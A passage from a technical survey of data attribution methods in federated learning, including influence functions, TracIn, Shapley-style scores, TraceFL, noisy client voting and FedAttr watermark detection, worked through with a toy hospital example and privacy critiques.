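A federation can compute many attribution scores without moving any records. When a hospital scores its own records, most of the information it lacks is a sum over all the hospitals' training examples, and each hospital can compute its own part of that sum.

### Adding up the curvature

In the toy example, hospital A holds z1 and z2, and hospital B holds z3. At the final model, the second derivatives of the losses add up to 5 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. The hospitals report these sums, and the server adds them and divides by the number of examples to get H = 2, the curvature for the pooled data. Hospital B can now compute the influence of z3 as −0.5 × ½ × (−2.5) = 0.625 per unit of extra weight, which gives −0.208 for removing it. Both results match a central calculation, whereas hospital B got −1.25 for removal when it used only its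 own curvature.

The hospitals need only the total, so in a federation of three or more they can use secure aggregation to hide their separate contributions. The same approach works for influence sketching. The hospitals' squared inputs add up to 5 and 1, for a total of 6, so z3's leverage is 1/6 instead of 1, and Cook's formula no longer divides by zero. For representer points, the hospitals can refit the last layer by ordinary federated training with one local step per round.

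A neural network's Hessian is too large to send, but influence functions only need its products with vectors, which are also sums over examples. The server sends out a vector, each hospital multiplies it by its local Hessian, and the server adds up the results. Each iteration of conjugate gradients therefore takes one round of communication. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the vector takes up 28 gigabytes, so 20 iterations would require every hospital to upload 560 gigabytes to explain one test example. EK-FAC would take less communication over many test examples, because its small matrices are averages over examples and the hospitals would combine them only once per model. Federated training methods already pool curvature in this way. *FedNL* (2021), for example, initializes its shared Hessian estimate to the average of the clients' Hessians.

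Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2022), in *A Practical Influence Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning*, call Koh and Liang's formula "ill-matched" to federated learning. One reason they give is that participants would have to transfer all their training or test data in every round. This objection, which *Lazy But Effective* (2025) repeats, seems mistaken because the hospitals can send products instead of data. The 2022 paper's other objections are sound: the calculation is slow for large networks, it assumes a convex loss, and the formula itself does not protect privacy.

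### When no party holds a whole record

In *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021) computed influence scores for logistic regression in vertical federated learning, which had seemed the hardest case for attribution because each party has only part of every training example. In their example, a financial company that knows applicants' incomes and the correct decisions trains a credit card approval model with a bank that knows their deposits. An analyst at the company notices that the model rejects half of the high-income applicants and believes it should reject none. The system ranks the training records by how much removing each one would lower that group's rejection rate.

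The first version, FedRain, computes H⁻¹ times the gradient of the complaint by conjugate gradients. Each party keeps its own half of every intermediate result. They use homomorphic encryption for steps that combine data from both parties, which lets one party add encrypted numbers and multiply them by its own numbers without being able to read them. Each party also adds random noise to a result before sending it to the other for decryption, and subtracts the noise afterwards. At the end, the company learns a score for every training record without receiving the bank's data.

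Calculations on encrypted numbers are 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary ones. FedRain can also expose the bank's data, because the company receives one number from the bank for each record in every training round and could solve for the data after enough rounds. With 1,000 records and 10 bank features, the security proof holds for only about 10 rounds, while logistic regression often needs many more. Liu and colleagues therefore designed Frog, in which each party trains its own small model and the two parties add their models' weighted outputs. Frog needs no encryption during training, but it replaces the original model with one that is easier to explain privately.

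Their definition of security is also weaker than differential privacy. It requires that infinitely many possible datasets fit the messages a party receives, but those datasets could all be close to the real one. The guarantee holds only if both parties follow the protocol.

### Running TracIn at every site

With TracIn, each hospital can score its own records on the models it saved, so no sum is needed. Because the hospitals all apply the same formula to the same models, they can merge their scores into one ranking of all the training records.

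To do this, every hospital needs the test example's gradient at each checkpoint, which may reveal the patient it came from. In the toy model, this gradient is θx² − xy, which is −1 at θ = 0 and −0.25 at θ = 0.75. The difference of 0.75 equals 0.75x², so x² = 1 and xy = 1. A hospital that receives both gradients can therefore work out that x and y are either both 1 or both −1. The test gradient comes from a single patient, whereas a hospital's training update usually averages over many.

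Homomorphic encryption could protect that patient. The hospital asking the question would send an encrypted test gradient, and the other hospitals would multiply it by their training gradients and return encrypted scores that only the first hospital could read. But that hospital would then learn scores for other hospitals' records, which carries all the risks of releasing scores. It could also send made-up gradients, each designed to extract one number from a training gradient.

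The hospitals also have to trust one another's scores. Influence functions allow a partial check, because their scores sum to zero at the minimum of the training loss. Hospital A's two removal scores sum to 0.208, so hospital B's must sum to −0.208. If hospital B reported +0.208 to avoid blame, hospital A would notice. With fifty hospitals, a nonzero total would not show which one had misreported, and the cause might instead be unfinished training.

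TracIn is less accurate when hospitals take several local steps per round. Suppose each hospital takes two steps from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25. Hospital B's first step raises its local θ to 1, and its second raises it to 1.75. TracIn gives z3 a credit of 0.333 for the second step if it scores the step on the broadcast model, where θ is still 0. It gives no credit if it uses hospital B's local model, where θ is 1 and the test gradient is zero. But after the server averages the two hospitals' models, the second step has raised the test loss by 0.008, which neither score reflects. More local steps make such errors more likely.

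### The effect of removing a client

Sometimes it is enough to know which hospital influenced the model. In the toy model, fully retraining without hospital A raises the test loss by 4.375, while fully retraining without hospital B lowers it by 0.125. *Toward Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) proposed Fed-Influence, which estimates such effects without retraining.

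To make the estimate, the server first recalculates the current round's average without the client's model. It then adds the effect of the client's absence from earlier rounds, which would have given the other clients a different starting point. It carries this difference forward by multiplying it by I − ηH for every local step, as in the unrolling calculation behind SOURCE.

Suppose the federation leaves out hospital B and takes one step per round. After the first round, the shared θ would be 0.625 instead of 0.75, a difference of −0.125. In the second round, hospital A's step would shrink this difference to −0.047. Leaving hospital B out of the second average would add another −0.219, for a total of −0.266. Retraining without hospital B gives exactly the same difference, because the toy loss is quadratic.

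In neural networks, the carried-over part can grow without limit. In one test, the estimate for one layer reached a size of about 10¹¹ after 200 rounds. Xue and colleagues fixed this by treating each layer separately and dropping the carried-over part in any layer where it starts to grow. They also replaced the full Hessian with an approximation computed from 50 sampled gradients per local step.

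The correlation between the estimated effects on test loss and those measured by full retraining was 0.99 for logistic regression, 0.80 for a simple image network on evenly distributed data, and 0.62 for a nonlinear network on uneven data. Using the scores to remove harmful clients during training also improved accuracy. Removing 30% of the clients in the logistic regression test raised it from 53.9% to 55.7%, but removing 5% in the hardest test raised it only from 76.1% to 76.5%.

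Xue and colleagues say their method strictly follows the principles of federated learning because the raw data stay with the clients. That is a generous reading, because the server needs each client's separate model, which secure aggregation would hide, and the gradients of individual training examples, which may reveal much more than an ordinary update. If the server also had the test gradient and the curvature, it could use those gradients to compute influence scores for the individual examples.

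### Dividing the credit among clients

Shapley-style scores divide a model's improvement among the clients that produced it. In each round, the server tries different combinations of the clients' updates and measures each resulting model's performance on test data. A client's score is the average improvement from adding its update, summed over the rounds. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes possible uses, such as dividing payments within a hospital consortium or removing suppliers from a data marketplace.

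The first round of the toy example lowers the test loss by 0.469. Hospital A receives credit for 0.199 of this reduction, and hospital B, which holds the typing error, receives credit for 0.270. Hospital B's larger share is correct for that round, because its update alone would have moved θ to 1, the best value for the test example. By the third round θ has passed 1, and the scores are 0.157 for hospital A and −0.198 for hospital B. A payment based on these scores would depend on when training stopped.

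Ten clients can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the empty set, and fifty in about 10¹⁵, so large federations have to sample combinations instead of evaluating them all. The server also needs either each client's separate update or many different sums of the updates, which weakens the protection of secure aggregation.

Gao and colleagues found that one participant can substantially inflate its own attribution score, and so change the other participants' shares, without reducing the model's accuracy. A consortium that pays its members by such scores therefore can't rely on the model's accuracy to reveal cheating.

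### Tracing a prediction through the neurons

Most contribution scores measure a client's effect on overall performance, but a doctor may want to know which hospital was responsible for one prediction. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) tries to identify the responsible client from the clients' weights. In federated averaging, each weight in the shared model is an average of the clients' weights, so a neuron's input from the previous layer splits exactly into one part per client. TraceFL multiplies each part by how strongly the neuron affects the prediction, gives later layers more importance, and adds up the results for each client.

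In tests on six collections of images and texts, TraceFL identified a responsible client about 99% of the time. But Gill and colleagues count a client as responsible if it holds training data with the predicted label, so if most clients have such data, a random choice will usually count as correct. In a more demanding test, one of ten clients had systematically wrong labels. TraceFL found that client in 99.3% of cases, compared with 32% for an older method on the image data. This is good evidence that TraceFL can find a client with an obvious fault, but the researchers did not check whether removing the client would change the prediction.

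The split also gives the clients credit for weights they received from the server. In the toy model at θ = 1.5, hospital A trains for one step and returns 1.19, while hospital B returns 2.13. Hospital A has two of the three examples, so its share of the prediction is 0.79 and hospital B's is 0.71. Hospital A ranks first even though z3 caused the error. Without training, the shares would have been 1.0 and 0.5, so training increased only hospital B's share. The common starting point doesn't affect the ranking when all clients have the same amount of data, but it still hides what clients contributed in earlier rounds. A hospital that took part in every round except the last would get no share.

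Gill and colleagues also added noise to the weights, as in differentially private training, and TraceFL still found a responsible client every time. They report the noise levels rather than ε, so it is hard to judge how strong the privacy protection was. A server running TraceFL needs each client's separate weights, so it can't use secure aggregation.

### Letting clients vote on one another's data

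Rokvic and colleagues ask only whether a client's data help or harm the model. They call their estimate "lazy" influence because it needs only the sign of the effect. In each round, every client is both a contributor and a tester:

1. The contributor trains the shared model's last layer for a few passes on its own data.
2. It clips the change, adds noise, and sends the new layer to all the other clients.
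3. Each tester checks whether the new layer lowers the loss on its own private test data, and votes yes or no.
4. Before sending the vote to the server, the tester randomly replaces it with a coin flip some of the time.
5. The server adds up the votes and rejects contributors with low totals.

At ε = 1, a tester reports its true vote about 62% of the time. This can be enough to recover the majority view because the noise averages out. If all 99 testers think a contribution helps, about 62 of the reported votes will be yes, with a standard deviation of about 5. If they all think it harms, about 37 will be yes. But a true vote of 60 to 39 in favor produces an average of 52 reported yes votes, and a true vote of 39 to 60 produces 47, so the noise can easily reverse the result.

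Rokvic and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They gave 30 clients mostly random labels. The table shows the results at ε = 1. "Uneven" means that clients had very different mixtures of classes.

| Data | Bad clients caught | Rejected clients that were bad |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 97% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 94% | 69% |
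| CIFAR-100, even | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 93% | 55% |

With 500 clients, the filter still caught most of the bad clients at ε = 0.75. The main problem is how many honest clients it rejected. When CIFAR-100 was split unevenly among clients, the filter caught about 28 of the 30 bad clients but rejected about 22 of the 70 honest ones. In a medical federation, the wrongly rejected hospitals might often be those with unusual patients, because the other hospitals have few similar patients in their test data. Rokvic and colleagues consider including bad data worse than excluding good data, which seems right for the random labels they tested but not necessarily for a model that must work for rare diseases.

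The experiment covered only one training round. The corrupted clients had random labels on 90% of their data, so subtler errors would probably be harder to find. The privacy guarantee for votes applies to each vote separately, but each client votes on 99 others using the same test data, and its votes together can reveal more about that data than a single vote does.

### Finding who used watermarked documents

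*FedAttr*, published in May 2026, is the most ambitious of these methods. It tries to attribute data to clients while secure aggregation is in use. Suppose a publisher licenses documents to several institutions, and some of them break the license by using the documents to fine-tune a shared language model. The publisher has put a watermark in the documents, either a slight preference for certain words or facts about invented companies. A model trained on the documents picks up the watermark, so testing the finished model can show that someone used the documents, but not which institutions did.

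The first step is to estimate each client's update from secure sums. The server takes the total for a random group that includes the client and subtracts the total for another random group that excludes the client and has one fewer member. On average the other clients' updates cancel out, leaving the client's own update. Suppose the client's update is 4 and four others have updates of 1, 2, 3 and 6. One pair of groups gives (4 + 1 + 2) − (3 + 6) = −2, and another gives (4 + 3 + 6) − (1 + 2) = 10. Both estimates are far off, but they average to 4.

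Next, the publisher tests the estimated update for the watermark. After the first round, the shared model already carries the watermark, so every client's version appears to contain it. Direct tests wrongly flagged 57% to 71% of the innocent clients, even when run on the true updates. The solution was to test the current model with and without the client's estimated update and take the difference between the two scores.

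The last step adds up the differences from all the rounds and divides the sum by the square root of the number of rounds. In the experiments, clients with watermarked data averaged at least 3.3 per round, and innocent clients stayed within 1.2 of zero. Over five rounds, 3.3 per round gives a combined score of 7.4 and 1.2 per round gives 2.7, so a threshold of 4 separates the two groups of clients.

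In one test, ten clients fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and three of them used data that was one-fifth watermarked documents. Within five rounds, the method identified all three and flagged none of the others, with both kinds of watermark and both aggregation rules tested. It also made no mistakes with 100 clients and a smaller model. When the clients' data were very uneven, it identified only 67% of the clients with watermarked data in five rounds, but all of them in ten. With the most uneven data tested, it identified 67% and wrongly flagged 11% of the other clients.

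These steps added 32 minutes to 8.5 hours of training, or 6.3%. This overhead was measured on a computing cluster and would probably be higher for institutions communicating over the internet. With the pairwise masks described earlier, each client would have to send its masked update about 55 extra times per round, because it would belong to that many groups on average.

### Does this defeat secure aggregation?

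Secure aggregation is meant to hide each client's update, but here the server estimates those updates. A proven bound limits how much one estimate can reveal about the true update, because the other clients' updates don't cancel completely and what remains acts as noise. The server rejects any choice of groups that would leave too little noise. The bound falls as the groups grow, but rises with the number of independent directions in which the updates vary.

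With ten clients, this noise has about 0.9 times the variance of the update itself. If the updates follow a normal distribution, the estimate then reveals about half a bit of information per independent direction in each round. That is little for one direction, but an update here has 24 million trainable numbers. The proof also assumes that the clients' data are similar, which hospitals' data often are not.

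The larger problem is that the proof covers one estimate sent to the publisher, while the server sees all the sums behind it. In the small example, one group's total is 7 (4 + 1 + 2) and another's is 3 (1 + 2), so the server can subtract them to get the client's exact update, 4. With ten clients, the server receives 100 different sums per round, which give it 100 equations in ten unknown updates. That is almost certainly enough to solve for every update exactly. The publisher gets ten estimates per round and might be able to do the same if it knew which clients were in each group.

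*FedAttr*'s claim that the protocol preserves the privacy of secure aggregation therefore holds only if the server doesn't combine the sums. *FedAttr* assumes a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn private information, and such a server could easily combine them. A trusted execution environment could solve the problem by computing the estimates and deleting the sums.

The researchers also assume that clients who break the license otherwise follow the protocol, but a client trying to avoid detection might first rewrite the documents to weaken the watermark.

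### Who learns the answer

These methods answer different questions and reveal different things along the way:

| Method | What it explains | Who learns the answer | What else someone learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with shared curvature | An example | The hospital that holds it | Hospitals see numbers computed from the test example |
| FedRain | An example split between two parties | The party that complained | It also sees partial results from the other party's data |
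| TracIn at each site | An example | The hospital that holds it | Hospitals see the test gradients |
| Fed-Influence | A client | The server | The server sees each client's model and some single-example gradients |
| Shapley-style scores | A client | The server | The server sees separate updates or many sums of them |
| TraceFL | A client's part in one prediction | The server | The server sees each client's weights and the test example |
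| "Lazy" influence | Whether a client's data help: yes or no | The server, from noisy votes | Other clients see part of a noisy update |
| *FedAttr* | Whether a client used watermarked data: yes or no | The publisher | The server can probably work out every update |

A federation could combine these methods to trace an error to specific records. Suppose noisy votes suggest that one hospital's data are harmful. That hospital could rank its own records with TracIn, correct or remove the worst ones, and rejoin training. The other hospitals wouldn't have to see the records or trust the ranking, because they could check on their own test data whether the shared model had improved.
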